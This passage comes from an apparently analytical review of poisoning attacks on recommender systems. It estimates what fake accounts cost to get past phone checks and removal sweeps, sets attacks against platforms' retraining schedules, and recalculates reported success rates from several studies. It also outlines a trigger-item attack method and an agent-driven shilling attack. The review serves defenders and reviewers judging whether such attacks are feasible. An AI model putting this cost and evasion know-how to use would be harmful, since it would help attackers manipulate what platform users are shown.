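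In a poisoning study, by contrast, the attacker chooses each profile's filler items, which determine whose taste the profile appears to share. In the miniature, with λ = 1, an extra star for film T from a fake profile with Ana's taste raised her predicted rating by 0.7. If a rented account's other activity had given it Dev's taste, the same extra star would raise Ana's predicted rating by only 0.36.

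Rented engagement could still promote an item. It resembles a random attack in which other customers pick the filler items, and random attacks achieved more than half of the optimized attack's gain in some of the experiments described earlier. But a quarter of a cent is not a good estimate of what an interaction costs in a profile built to a design, because someone has to open or buy the account, keep exclusive control of it, and perform every filler interaction as well as the one with the target item.

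The NATO team controlled only 28 accounts from start to finish, the ones that published its posts. After two months, Bluesky had removed all four of the team's accounts there, and X had removed two of four. These accounts received a lot of fake engagement, so they were more conspicuous than most profiles in a poisoning attack would be.

### Phone and identity checks

Phone checks add around ten cents to the cost of most accounts, which deters casual abuse but not a funded campaign. Laws can raise the price by making SIM cards harder to buy anonymously, or they can restrict supply. After Russia banned registration by third parties, vendors stopped selling Russian verifications in September 2025 but kept selling those from other countries.

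Identity checks would be harder to pass in bulk, but platforms seldom ask ordinary users for documents. Prices for advertising accounts give some idea of the effect of stricter checks. According to PPC Land, a YouTube account that could already place advertisements cost €12.93, compared with €0.067 for an ordinary one. On Facebook, an advertising account cost €1.44 and an ordinary one €0.086. VKontakte required advertisers to pass a government-run identity check, and the NATO team left the platform out of the advertising test.

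If a shop's recommender gave little weight to accounts that had not passed such a check, the relevant price for an attacker would be closer to the higher figures. A reviewer who knows that a platform treats new accounts differently can reasonably reject a cost estimate based on the cheapest accounts.

### Limits per device and address

A platform can refuse a sign-up when too many accounts share a phone, a browser or an internet address. If it allowed five accounts per device, an attacker would need 2,000 devices, or convincing imitations of them, to create 10,000 accounts. Anton Dek, the lead author of the *Science* paper, says in the University of Cambridge article that some platforms may ban an internet address after a failed registration. The attacker can then lose the use of that address as well as the price of the verification.

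Facebook and Bluesky suspended the NATO team's automated accounts immediately, even though the program could receive working verification codes. The platforms probably detected the accounts from something other than the phone number, such as the device, the address or the speed of registration.

A family, an office or thousands of customers of one mobile network may share an IP address, so a platform that blocked every busy address would turn away genuine users. Sellers take advantage of this by sending their traffic through mobile networks.

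### Limits on how fast an account can act

Most platforms restrict how many comments, follows or ratings one account can make in a day. How much this slows a poisoning attack depends on the size of the profiles. An account limited to 50 ratings a day could complete a 20-item profile in a few minutes, but would need about 68 days for one of Lam and Riedl's profiles, which rated all 3,404 films.

A slow profile is also exposed to removal for longer. Facebook removed 39 percent of the sellers' accounts in five weeks, so 61 percent survived. If the risk of removal were the same every day, only 38 percent would last the 68 days. Fewer large profiles therefore survive under a rate limit, even if the limit itself never blocks anything.

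Sellers may now have to work more slowly. They delivered 96 percent of the ordered engagement within three days in 2024, and about 76.5 percent in 2025. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues interpret the slower delivery as evidence of better detection, but it could also reflect the larger and different group of sellers they used in 2025.

### Purchase requirements

Some shops accept a review only from a customer who bought the item, or mark other reviews as unverified. A recommender can apply the same rule by learning only from orders. Each fake interaction then costs the attacker the price of a product, and automation will not reduce that cost.

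Attackers can recover some of the money they spend on fake purchases. A seller who buys their own target item gets most of the money back, losing only the platform's commission and delivery costs. Filler items come from other sellers, so the attacker loses that money unless they return or resell the goods. A platform can remove refunded orders from the training data, but it may take weeks to learn of a return.

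The rule also leaves the platform with less information. Most people click on many more items than they buy, so a recommender that ignored clicks would have very little data on new customers or rarely bought products. Many platforms will accept some risk of manipulation to keep using clicks.

### Removal sweeps and groups that act together

Platforms also search existing accounts for fakes. *In a World That Counts* (Li, Martinez and colleagues, 2015) describes a system that Google used on YouTube comments. Each day, the system built a network of accounts from the previous 30 days of activity. It linked two accounts if they had commented on the same video, and made the link stronger the more videos they shared. It then looked for a tightly linked group around each account that YouTube's other defences had already identified as abusive.

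In August 2015, a search from 955 seeds found about 24,000 accounts, around 8,500 of them from more than one seed. The team reviewed 36 of these 8,500 by hand and judged all of them fake. Of the accounts found from a single seed, it reviewed 100 from groups in which more than 70 percent of all possible pairs were linked, and judged 98 fake. Accuracy could be lower in less densely linked groups. The review also does not measure how many fake accounts the search missed.

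A poisoning attack leaves traces in this kind of network. If 500 fake profiles all interact with the target item, they form 124,750 linked pairs. One shared item is weak evidence, because the item's genuine fans share it too. The links are more suspicious if the profiles also share unusual filler items. A study that tests only whether each fake profile looks normal by itself does not test this form of detection.

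A rule that distrusted only new accounts would have missed most of the 36 fake accounts. One was less than ten days old and had already made more than 253 posts, but the most common age was between six months and a year and a half, and the oldest account was over six years old. Li, Martinez and colleagues don't say whether these accounts had been fake from the start.

Google used two penalties. The milder one deleted the fake engagement an account had produced that day and left the account open. The severe one closed the account, which Google did only when it was very confident. An attacker who saw that all 500 accounts could still log in would not know how many of their interactions remained.

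Stricter sweeps catch more genuine users by mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the average precision of enforcement on Facebook at about 91 percent in the first half of the year, so roughly 9 percent of actions were wrong. The figure is not specific to fake accounts, but it helps explain why platforms leave some suspicious accounts alone.

### What removal counts leave out

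Meta (2026) reported that it took action against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. VAB, an advertising trade group, counted 3.5 billion Facebook bans in all of 2025, according to PPC Land. TikTok removed 76.9 million fake accounts in the second quarter of 2025, according to The Himalayan Times, and 147.7 million in the fourth, according to Arab News' *TikTok reinforces commitment to a safer digital space in MENA* (2026). It took action against 86 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Nepali Times' *TikTok Q1 report*.

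These figures count removals over three months, and a reader judging an attack needs to know how many fakes exist at a given moment. The two are related by a simple rule:

fake accounts present = fake accounts removed per day × average days before removal

Facebook's 1.1 billion removals average about 12 million a day. If the accounts lasted an hour on average, about 500,000 would exist at any moment, and if they lasted ten days, 120 million would. Meta says it finds many fakes within minutes, which suggests that a large share of the removed accounts never had time to influence a recommender. Neither estimate includes fakes that Meta never finds.

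A rising count is just as hard to interpret, because attackers may have opened more accounts or the platform may have become better at finding them. Greer (2025), a policy director at TikTok, attributed an increase in removals of fake engagement and fake accounts in Europe to better detection. A falling count could also reflect better controls if the platform had begun blocking more fakes at sign-up.

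Companies also differ in how they separate blocked accounts from removed ones. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* excludes blocked sign-ups, which number in the millions each day, while TikTok's US business publishes them separately. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *TikTok US shares Q2 account enforcement data* that the business removed over 14 million fake accounts and blocked the creation of nearly 65 million spam accounts in the second quarter of 2026. Adding the two figures would make its enforcement look more than five times as large as removals alone, without changing how many fake accounts remained.

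According to Meta's *Scam Protection Center* (2026), the company found 99.9 percent of the fake accounts it removed in late 2025 before anyone reported them. That figure covers only accounts Meta removed, so it excludes any that neither Meta nor its users noticed. In the NATO experiment, which began with accounts known to be fake, Facebook removed only 39 percent in five weeks.

Meta estimates that the fake accounts remaining on Facebook equaled about 4 percent of daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5 percent in the fourth. Removals rose by 59 percent between the two quarters.

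Meta's 5 percent estimate is weak support for the 5 percent fake-user fraction in poisoning studies, because it covers every fake account on Facebook, including personal profiles that people set up for a business or a pet. It shows that fakes can make up 5 percent of a very large platform in total, but it gives little indication of how many any one person could control.

### From accounts needed to accounts created

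To have enough fake profiles left in the training data, the attacker has to start with more:

accounts to create = accounts needed ÷ (sign-up success × survival until training)

Survival is the share of registered accounts whose interactions are still in the data when the model trains, so it depends on the platform's retraining schedule. The table applies the formula to two budgets. It uses the Cambridge team's two sign-up rates for Facebook, with "over 90" percent rounded down to 90, and the NATO team's five-week survival rates for TikTok, Facebook and X. Each attempt costs ten cents, whether or not it works.

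| Case | Sign-up success | Survival | Attempts for 500 accounts | Cost | Attempts for 10,000 accounts | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 96% | 580 | $58 | 11,600 | $1,160 |
| Middle | 90% | 61% | 910 | $91 | 18,200 | $1,820 |
| Strict | 21% | 18% | 13,200 | $1,320 | 265,000 | $26,500 |

These cases combine measurements from different platforms and from rented accounts, so they are illustrations, not forecasts for any one service. They also leave out devices, internet addresses and the work of running the accounts. Still, the lenient and strict cases differ by a factor of 23, while a 1 percent and a 5 percent attack differ by a factor of 5. Account survival is therefore more uncertain than the fake-user fraction, and a paper that discusses only the fraction omits the larger source of uncertainty.

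The costs are also low. Mao and colleagues thought an attack with 10,000 accounts would be hard to carry out, but a company with $26,500 to spend could get that many past phone verification. If such attacks are impractical, it is more likely because building 10,000 plausible histories takes work and the platform may find the accounts.

Supply limits much larger attacks. Creating ten million accounts, or 1 percent of a billion users, would take 265 million attempts in the strict case. Vendors in the Cambridge study stock millions of verifications for the US and the UK, spread over hundreds of platforms. Buying on this scale would probably raise the price. In the month before national elections, the price of a Telegram account rose by an average of 12 percent and that of a WhatsApp account by 15 percent, which the Cambridge team attributes to demand.

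The sellers also seem to be small. Latvia's Financial Intelligence Unit traced payments to four of the ten in the NATO experiment, and the largest had received about $10,200 a month. Even without any losses, ten million verifications at ten cents each would cost $1 million, or about eight years of that seller's traced income. The seller probably had other payment addresses, so its real income may have been higher.

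The formula uses averages, which can hide the attacker's main risk of losing every account at once. If each account independently has a 61 percent chance of surviving, an attacker who registers 820 can count on having about 500 left. But the average would be the same if the platform caught the whole group 39 percent of the time and missed it otherwise. The attacker would then have either 820 accounts or none, and registering more would not help. Because systems like YouTube's look for groups, a coordinated attack probably falls between these extremes, and a study can model this by removing fake profiles in clusters.

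### Adding the price of the interactions

An account affects the recommender only through what it does, so the full cost has a second part:

total cost = accounts to create × price per attempt + (accounts needed ÷ survival) × interactions per account × price per interaction

The second part covers accounts that pass sign-up, including those the platform later removes, since the attacker has usually paid for their interactions by then. It leaves out the sign-up success rate because accounts that fail at sign-up never interact with anything.

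An earlier study that Dek co-wrote found that about ten dollars buys 90,000 fake views or 200 fake comments, or about a hundredth of a cent per view and five cents per comment. The table uses these as rough prices, with the middle case from above and 20 interactions per profile. For purchases, it assumes that the average product costs $10 and that the attacker recovers none of the money.

| What the recommender learns from | Price per interaction | 500 accounts needed | 10,000 accounts needed |
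|---|---|---|---|
| Views or clicks | $0.0001 | $93 | $1,860 |
| Comments or reviews | $0.05 | $910 | $18,200 |
| Purchases | $10 | $164,000 | $3.3 million |

Attacking the recommender that counts purchases costs nearly 1,800 times as much as attacking the one that counts clicks, with the same accounts and controls. Almost all of the money in the click attack goes on opening accounts, so better sign-up checks that raise the price of an account would raise the attacker's total almost in proportion. Accounts make up less than a tenth of a percent of the total in the purchase attack, so doubling their price would add less than a tenth of a percent.

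The click and comment prices are for rented engagement, and interactions from profiles the attacker controls could cost more. Some rented views may also come from visitors who are not logged in, which would add nothing to the rating matrix. The price of a useful click is therefore uncertain, but it would have to be 10,000 times the price of a rented click to match the price of a one-dollar product.

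The number of interactions per profile matters more when each interaction is more expensive, so an attack that uses few accounts can still cost a lot. If the platform trains only on accounts with at least five interactions, an attacker might make just five purchases per account, which would reduce the cost for 500 accounts to about $41,000. A single profile like Lam and Riedl's, with 3,404 items at $10 each, would cost $34,000.

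Many studies can't support this calculation because they test recommenders on data that mixes different kinds of interaction or replaces one kind with another. When researchers turn MovieLens ratings into ones and zeros, a one could stand for a click that costs a hundredth of a cent or a purchase that costs ten dollars, and the hit ratio is the same either way. To judge whether an attacker could afford the attack, readers have to decide which kind of platform the experiment represents.

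### Whether the attack would pay

Hurley, O'Mahony and Silvestre (2007), in *Attacking Recommender Systems*, examined how an attack's success depends on the number of ratings inserted, and developed a framework for comparing the attacker's gains with the financial cost. They concluded that outside attackers can profit even when they have to pay to insert ratings.

A simple version of the comparison is:

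profit = extra people reached × share who buy × profit per sale − cost of the attack

In Huang and colleagues' attack on MovieLens 1M, for example, 302 fake profiles put the target item into the top ten for about 50 more people. Suppose 2 percent of the people who see a recommendation buy the item and each sale earns the seller $5. Each extra person reached is then worth ten cents, and the whole attack earns $5. In the middle case above, verifying enough accounts to have 302 left would cost $55, so the attack loses money even before adding the cost of interactions.

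The result changes if the platform is larger. With 1,000 times as many users and the same increase in the hit ratio, the attack would reach about 50,000 people and earn $5,000. But this recommender learns from implicit feedback, where the same number of fake profiles may have much less effect on a larger platform. If each profile also had to buy 20 ten-dollar items, the attack would cost about $99,000, and the attacker would have to reach nearly a million extra people to break even.

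A cost per rating, as in the 2007 analysis, leaves out failed sign-ups, accounts that the platform removes before training, and the effort of collecting data to design the profiles. It also leaves out the risk that a seller who is caught will lose their own shop on the platform, which for an established business could outweigh all the other expenses. These omissions make attacks look more profitable than they are.

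An attacker could buy advertising instead of using fake accounts. In its advertising test, the NATO team bought 206,234 views for €130, or about €0.63 per thousand. At that price, showing an advertisement 50,000 times would cost around €32, less than the $55 for verifying accounts in the example. People may trust a recommendation more than an advertisement, and some products can't be advertised at all. But for a seller who only wants exposure, advertising is often a cheaper option with no risk of a ban.

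The calculation assumes an attacker who wants to profit from sales. Someone who wants to spread a political message or damage a competitor may accept a loss, so the number of sales doesn't indicate whether they would try. A reviewer can still compare the cost with the budget these attackers could plausibly have.

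## Setting the attack against the platform's retraining schedule

A platform has time to find and remove fake accounts before it next retrains its model. After retraining, new genuine data begins to dilute the fake interactions, and the platform may stop using old data. Few poisoning experiments include any of these processes.

### The usual experiment

Researchers usually add all the fake profiles to a dataset at once, train the recommender from scratch on the combined data, and measure the effect once. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Recommender Systems* (2024) treats training on original plus malicious data as the standard formulation. *Diversity-aware Dual-promotion Poisoning Attack on Sequential Recommendation* (2025) follows the same pattern, as do Zhang and colleagues with AlignPoison.

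Studies of attacks that run in stages also usually measure the effect only once, at the end. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of AI agents that add fake interactions over several rounds. After each round, the agents check the recommendations their own accounts receive and adjust their plan. The reported hit ratio comes from one matrix containing the fake data from every round. On a live platform, the agents would have to wait for the model to update before they could learn from a round. If the platform retrained weekly, ten rounds would take about ten weeks.

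The usual experiment leaves out:

- fake profiles that the platform removes before training
- the attacker's wait for the next update, which matters for a concert ticket or a news video
- genuine interactions that arrive after the attack, including those of people who saw the target item because of it
- old data that the platform stops using
- whether the new model starts from scratch or continues from the previous version
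- how long the effect lasts

Leaving out removal makes an attack look stronger than it would be, while leaving out people's reactions could make it look weaker, because genuine clicks on the target item would add to the effect. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an end-to-end deployment and left out the timing of fake activity.

### How deployed recommenders update

*TGR* (2026) and *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describe industrial systems that collect data for a fixed period and then update the model in one batch. *GenPage* (2026) describes a Netflix model that builds homepages and is too expensive to retrain from scratch every day. Each daily update therefore continues from the previous day's version, using the newest data and a sample of older data. At longer intervals, Netflix also trains the model on a broad stretch of history.

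Other platforms use a sliding window, which limits each update to recent data. *X-split Argus* (Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) describes an advertising model trained this way. *TBGRecall* (2025) describes a shopping recommender with so much data that training on one day's worth could take five days. Its engineers divide users at random into ten groups and train on one group at a time.

Continuous training has no separate batches once the model is live. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented example, ByteDance's system. The model first trains on stored data. After launch, a training copy keeps learning from a live stream of clicks, likes and other actions, and regularly sends its changes to the copy that serves users. The full model is several terabytes, so the system transfers only the vectors that have changed since the last update. The neural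 network's shared weights change more slowly, and the system transfers them once a day.

*Rec-Distill* (2026) presents this sequence of batch then streaming training as the general pattern in industrial recommendation and advertising. According to *TAGR* (2026), the Chinese video company Kuaishou also continuously trains its live-stream advertising system, which has more than 400 million daily users. *Sona Technical Report* (2026), which covers Yandex Music, and *Memory Layer* (2026) give exact delays for two more continuously trained systems.

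| System | Time between updates | Data in each update |
|---|---|---|
| *TGR* | A week, for example | Not specified |
| *OneReason Technical Report* | A day | That day's interactions |
| *GenPage*, Netflix | A day, plus occasional larger runs | Latest day and a sample of older data |
| *TBGRecall*, online shopping | About a day | Latest ten days, from a tenth of users |
| Ploshkin and colleagues, advertising | A day, with a further one to two days before launch | Latest three days |
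| *Sona Technical Report*, Yandex Music | 10 minutes | Live stream, typically 45 minutes from event to updated model |
| Liu and colleagues, ByteDance | About a minute for vectors, a day for shared weights | Live stream |
| *Memory Layer* | About 20 seconds, down from 5 minutes | Live stream |

These intervals come from engineering teams that chose to publish their methods, so they probably overrepresent large companies with fast systems. A small shop might retrain much less often.

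Faster updates also make recommendations more accurate, so a platform loses some accuracy if it delays updates to check for fakes. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of update speed on a public dataset covering a week of advertising clicks, training on five days and simulating a live stream with the other two. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that the model ranks a clicked advertisement above one that nobody clicked. AUC was about 79.4 percent for a model that stopped learning after the first five days, 79.66 percent with updates every five hours, and 79.80 percent with updates every half hour.

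On this dataset, updating the model every five hours instead of every half hour would lower AUC by only 0.14 percentage points. The loss may be larger on a live platform. In a week-long test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved AUC by 14 to 18 percent over batch training, though that test did not compare different update intervals.

### What each schedule does to an attack

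Batch training gives the platform time to remove fake data before the model trains on it. If the platform trains once a week and fake interactions arrive evenly through the week, they wait an average of three and a half days before being used. The shopping recommender in *TBGRecall* may allow longer. If it trains on one group of users per day, each group's turn comes every ten days, so the platform has up to ten days to remove a fake account from the data.

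A delay after training doesn't help the platform in the same way. The advertising model that Ploshkin and colleagues describe goes live a day or two after its training data ends. If the platform finds fake clicks after training, it has to either retrain the model or launch one that those clicks have influenced.

The effect of a sliding window depends on whether the platform retrains each model from scratch. If it does, and the window is 30 days, an interaction loses all direct influence on its thirty-first day. If training continues from the previous version, the model keeps what it learned from older data until newer data overwrites it. The two windowed systems in the table appear to continue training from the previous version, so an attack may outlast their three- and ten-day windows.

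Deleting a fake interaction has a similarly limited effect at Netflix. This keeps the interaction out of future samples of old data, but the model has already learned from it. The next large training run would remove its influence only if that run starts from fresh weights.

With continuous training, a fake interaction can influence recommendations within minutes. Monolith trains on each example only once, so deleting a fake click from the log afterwards does not undo its effect. The platform has to wait for newer data to correct the vector or retrain from a cleaned log.

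Automatic checks can still run before training. Yandex Music groups a user's plays into sessions, which takes at least 15 minutes, and puts them through fraud and bot filters. Another filter limits the influence of users with very short histories, which many new fake accounts would have. Monolith ignores users and items that appear only a few times and deletes those that have been inactive for a set period. Liu and colleagues introduced these rules to save memory, but the rules could also prevent a fake account with very few interactions from getting its own vector.

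One platform can also have several schedules. At Yandex Music, the part of the model that ranks tracks learns partly from a larger "teacher" model, which trained on a year of listening data. The company refreshes the teacher every 24 hours. Within an hour, a burst of fake plays might therefore affect which tracks the system proposes, but it might take longer to affect the teacher's scores.

Fresh genuine data weakens an attack under any schedule, but the speed differs. Take the earlier case in which 20 genuine users gave film T two stars and ten fake profiles gave it five. Suppose everyone has the same taste, so that T's vector is a single number, its predicted rating. Ignoring the penalty λ, a model trained on the full history predicts the average of all the ratings. A continuously trained model moves a small step towards each new rating:

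new prediction = old prediction + η × (new rating − old prediction)

The table uses a step size, η, of 0.05 and assumes that all later genuine ratings are also two stars.

| Moment | Trained on full history | Trained continuously |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| After ten fake ratings | 3.00 | 3.20 |
| After 20 new genuine ratings | 2.60 | 2.43 |
| After 50 new genuine ratings | 2.38 | 2.09 |

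Continuous training makes the effect slightly larger at first but much shorter-lived. How quickly the film's predicted rating recovers depends on how many genuine ratings the film gets, not on elapsed time, so the boost could last for years if an obscure film gets one rating a month. If the attack brings the film new viewers who like it, their ratings could keep its predicted rating high after the fake ratings' influence fades.

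### Counting the fake profiles at each retraining

For a batch system with a window, the number of fake profiles in the data at each retraining is easy to estimate. Suppose 1,000 fake profiles interact with the target item immediately after a weekly retraining, and the platform always retrains from scratch on the latest 30 days. Then

fake profiles in the data = 1,000 × sᵗ while their interactions are at most 30 days old, and 0 after that

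where t is the number of weeks since the attack and s is the share of fake accounts that survive each week. In the previous section, Facebook removed 39 percent of sellers' accounts in five weeks and X removed 82 percent. If the risk is the same every week, s is the fifth root of the surviving share, which gives 0.906 for Facebook and 0.710 for X. The example also assumes that removing an account removes its interactions from the training data.

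| Retraining | Age of the fake interactions | Profiles left at Facebook's removal rate | Profiles left at X's removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7 days | 906 | 710 |
| Second | 14 days | 821 | 504 |
| Third | 21 days | 743 | 357 |
| Fourth | 28 days | 673 | 254 |
| Fifth | 35 days | 0 | 0 |

At the fifth retraining, 610 accounts still exist at Facebook's rate and 180 at X's, but their interactions have left the window. The usual experiment would train only once, on all 1,000 profiles.

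With daily retraining, the first affected model would include 986 or 952 profiles. With retraining every four weeks, it would include only 673 or 254. If the platform retrains less often, it removes more fakes before they have any effect, but it then uses the affected model for four weeks instead of one day.

To keep 906 profiles in the data at every weekly retraining, the attacker would have to add about 288 new ones a week at Facebook's removal rate, or 497 at X's. Over a year, the attacker would need roughly 15,000 or 26,000 accounts for an attack that a study would describe as using about 900. If old accounts could interact with the target again, for instance by replaying a song, the attacker would need to replace only the accounts the platform removed, or about 9 or 29 percent a week. A study of a lasting campaign should therefore report how many accounts the campaign uses over time,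 as well as how many are present in one training set.

### Fake views on YouTube

Outsiders rarely see when a platform removes fake interactions. Castaldo, Frasca and colleagues (2022), in *Doing data science with platforms crumbs*, found indirect evidence in YouTube's public view counts, which fall when the company removes views it considers illegitimate. They examined whether these corrections come too late to stop fake views from helping a video spread.

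Researchers recorded the hourly view counts of 270,133 videos from 1,064 French news and politics channels between January 2021 and May 2022, following each video for a week after publication. They detected corrections to the view counts of 61 percent of the videos and about 90 percent of the channels. The corrections totalled around 22.5 million views, an average of 0.5 percent of all views. One-fifth of the videos accounted for more than 80 percent of the corrections.

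Most corrections took place between 4 and 6 p.m., which suggests that YouTube ran the process once a day. For a typical video, large corrections began at about 5 p.m. on the day after publication, when the video already had most of its views. Only about 10 percent of corrections came before a video had reached 80 percent of its genuine views, and 54 percent came after it had stopped gaining them.

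Recommendations can change within a day. When Castaldo and colleagues checked YouTube's trending page on seven days, about three-quarters of the top videos were less than a day old. If a platform corrected its training data once a day, a fake view would stay in the data for 12 hours on average, even if the platform recognized it immediately. A model like Yandex Music's would typically have learned from the view within 45 minutes, while a model retrained weekly would usually train on the corrected data.

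The study doesn't show that fake views caused any video to spread. YouTube doesn't publish when a fake view occurred, so a late correction could be a quick response to a late fake view. The public counter may also lag behind the data that trains the recommender.

The method may also make corrections look later than they were. An hourly count falls only if YouTube removes more views than the video gains in that hour, so corrections are hardest to see while a video is popular. Castaldo and colleagues trained a model to find hidden corrections and tested it on a smaller dataset with counts every five minutes. The model reduced the share of corrected views they missed from 66 to 36 percent. If the missed corrections were mostly early ones, the 10 percent figure is too low.

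Castaldo and colleagues also found that channels with more fake views had more genuine ones. They accept that this can't establish cause, and large channels may attract more of both. Their formula for the relationship seems to have its two variables reversed, because as printed it gives more fake views than genuine ones.

### Does poisoning survive later retraining?

There appear to be only two experiments that follow a poisoned recommender through several rounds of retraining, though a few others may exist. Neither measures how long a promoted item stays in people's recommendations after the attacker stops.

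In *Temporal Defences for Robust Recommendations*, Lathia, Hailes and Capra simulated weekly retraining on five samples of 10,000 Netflix users. Each week the recommender trained on all earlier ratings and predicted the new ones. In week 125, the researchers added 100 fake users, each of whom gave random ratings to about 10,000 films. The prediction error rose and stayed higher through all later updates.

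This is weaker evidence of persistence than it seems, because each week's error is an average over every prediction made up to then. One bad week would keep that average high even if the recommender had recovered completely. Some lasting damage is still likely, since the fake ratings stayed in the training data. But the attack was also enormous, with a million fake ratings, nearly half the number that 10,000 average Netflix users gave over the whole period of the dataset.

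Lathia and colleagues also tested slower attacks, in which the 100 fake users spread the same number of ratings over 10, 20, 50 or 100 weeks. The longer an attack took, the less it changed the error, probably because more genuine ratings arrived in the meantime. An experiment that adds all the fake data at once may therefore overstate the effect of a slow attack with the same budget.

A simple defence made the fast attack useless. The recommender counted a user's first-week ratings only after that user came back in a later week, and the fake users never came back. Attackers could get around this rule by having the fake users return, but they would have to keep the accounts active for longer and would lose some of the benefit of acting quickly.

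*Analyzing Temporal Effects of Cumulative Malicious User Injections in Sequential Recommendation*, a two-page conference poster by Kim and Choi, studies a recommender that predicts each user's next choice. They divided MovieLens 1M and a set of Foursquare check-ins into seven periods and trained the recommender on all the data accumulated up to each one. The fake users started at 0.5, 1, 5 or 10 percent of the total, and each interacted with 25 items from a list of 200 targets. Accuracy generally fell as the share of fake users rose.

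Their number also grew by 50 percent each period, so the last period had about 11 times as many as the first. The growth of the attack alone could explain the increasing damage. Because the attack never stops, the experiment can't show how fast its effect would fade. It also measures accuracy, diversity and popularity bias, not how often the system recommends the target items.

Research on other kinds of machine learning offers limited help. In *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning*, Wang and Chaudhuri (2018) began a systematic study of attacks on models that learn from a stream of data, noting that most earlier work assumed a fixed dataset. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still listed gradual poisoning and attacks on incrementally updated models as topics for future research.

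To test how long an attack's effect lasts, researchers could add fake profiles before one update, stop the attack, and report the target item's hit ratio after every later update as new genuine data arrives. They could repeat the test with different rates of fake-profile removal, and with models retrained from scratch or updated from the previous version. Without such a test, the hit ratio in a typical study describes only the first model trained on the fake data.

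## Recalculating the reported success rate

The hit ratio from such an experiment is easy to misread, because researchers often present it as a multiple or a percentage without the number of people behind it. Two short calculations make different studies easier to compare:

extra people reached = (hit ratio after − hit ratio before) × genuine users evaluated

extra people per fake profile = extra people reached ÷ number of fake profiles

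### A 150-fold rise on Yelp

*Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems* (Fang, Gong and Liu, 2020) reports that adding 0.5 percent fake users to a Yelp dataset put a randomly chosen item in the top ten recommendations of 150 times as many people as before.

The dataset has 11,534 users, so a 0.5 percent budget is 58 fake profiles. The average HR@10 of ten target items rose from 0.0015 to 0.2262, or from about 17 users to 2,609. The table shows both calculations for all five tested budgets.

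| Fake profiles | HR@10 after the attack | Multiple of the starting value | Extra people reached | Extra people per fake profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (0.3%) | 0.0643 | 43 | 724 | 21 |
| 58 (0.5%) | 0.2262 | 151 | 2,592 | 45 |
| 115 (1%) | 0.4415 | 294 | 5,075 | 44 |
| 346 (3%) | 0.5429 | 362 | 6,244 | 18 |
| 577 (5%) | 0.6813 | 454 | 7,841 | 14 |

The multiples are so large partly because the starting value is close to zero. The top-ten lists have about 115,000 places for a catalogue of 25,229 items, so an average item appears in fewer than five lists. If the target items had started in five lists instead of 17, the same final result would have been a 500-fold rise, and if they had started in none, the multiple would have been undefined. A bestseller that already appeared in a tenth of the lists could rise at most tenfold, even if the attack put it in every list.

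The recalculated result is still large, since 58 fake profiles reached an extra 22 percent of users. But the average item in this dataset has only about 20 ratings, so 58 fake profiles would supply nearly three-quarters of that item's ratings. The attacker also knew every rating, the algorithm and its settings.

The new method contributed less than the headline result suggests. With the same 58 profiles, an older attack by Li and colleagues that picked its filler items at random reached an HR@10 of 0.1623, or 72 percent of the headline gain. The new attack did slightly better without selecting influential users, reaching 0.2304.

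### How IndirectAD tries to use fewer accounts

Mao and colleagues published IndirectAD, the 0.05 percent attack mentioned earlier, in November 2025 and later revised the paper. They assume that poisoning typically requires at least 1 percent of users, but the Yelp results suggest this was never a firm minimum, since 0.3 percent already had a clear effect.

Like AlignPoison, IndirectAD uses a trigger item, in this case one that is easier than the target to get recommended to the people the attacker wants to reach. The attack has four steps:

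1. The attacker trains a surrogate model on part of the data. In the experiments, this was half of the users.
2. They test each candidate trigger with one round of optimization and choose the one that responds best.
3. They create fake profiles with random interactions and add both the trigger and the target to them.
4. They adjust the profiles to minimize α × (target loss) + (1 − α) × (trigger loss), where each loss is lower when the surrogate recommends that item more strongly. Mao and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives the two items equal weight.

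In the small example from the first section, the system already recommends film D to Ana. An attacker who wanted to show her film T could use D as the trigger. Fake profiles that contain both films would make the model associate D with T, so people who are recommended D would become more likely to be recommended T.

### How many people the percentages represent

Mao and colleagues measured HR@20 only among the users the attacker wanted to reach. In the main Amazon Books test, these users were one group with similar histories. Against WRMF, five fake profiles raised the hit ratio from zero to 0.381 percent, and ten raised it to 1.143 percent.

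Every Books percentage in the main results is a whole multiple of 1/1,050. If the group had 1,050 members, 0.381 percent is probably four users and 1.143 percent probably twelve. I inferred these counts from the arithmetic.

The five fake profiles may have reached fewer than four users per test. In a second experiment, the target group was a random third of users, and the results are multiples of about 1/25,627. The dataset has only 21,965 users, so each result must be an average over several target items or runs. The denominator fits seven tests on 3,661 people each, a third of half the dataset. The denominators for the main results on Books (1,050), Steam games (847) and MovieLens (952) are also divisible by seven. If those results are averages over seven tests too, the Books group had 150 people, and the fake profiles reached an average of just over half a person per test.

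The next table converts the percentages into hits on this basis. A hit is one appearance of a target item in one person's top 20.

| Recommender | Fake profiles | Similar users, HR@20 | Hits out of 1,050 | Random users, HR@20 | Hits out of 25,627 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 5 | 0.3810% | 4 | 0.0117% | 3 |
| WRMF | 10 | 1.1429% | 12 | 0.4019% | 103 |
| ItemAE | 5 | 0.0952% | 1 | 0.0234% | 6 |
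| ItemAE | 10 | 0.7619% | 8 | 0.2849% | 73 |
| Mult-VAE | 5 | 0.4762% | 5 | 0.3278% | 84 |
| Mult-VAE | 10 | 0.7619% | 8 | 0.4956% | 127 |

Mao and colleagues conclude that the attack works better on similar users. This is true of the hit ratio, but in five of the six rows the attack got more hits among random users, because that group was about 24 times as large. A seller who wants exposure would probably prefer 103 hits to 12. If there were seven tests, 103 hits would be about 15 people per test, or 1.5 per fake profile. The Yelp attack reached 45 people per profile, but its attacker knew much more and its recommender learned from star ratings.

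The attack could still be harmful despite the small counts, since five accounts cost very little. If the 0.381 percent held for a target group of one million people, the item would reach 3,810 of them. But IndirectAD attacks models of implicit feedback, and for these models the same percentage of fake users may have a different effect on a larger platform.

### Checking for noise and missing baselines

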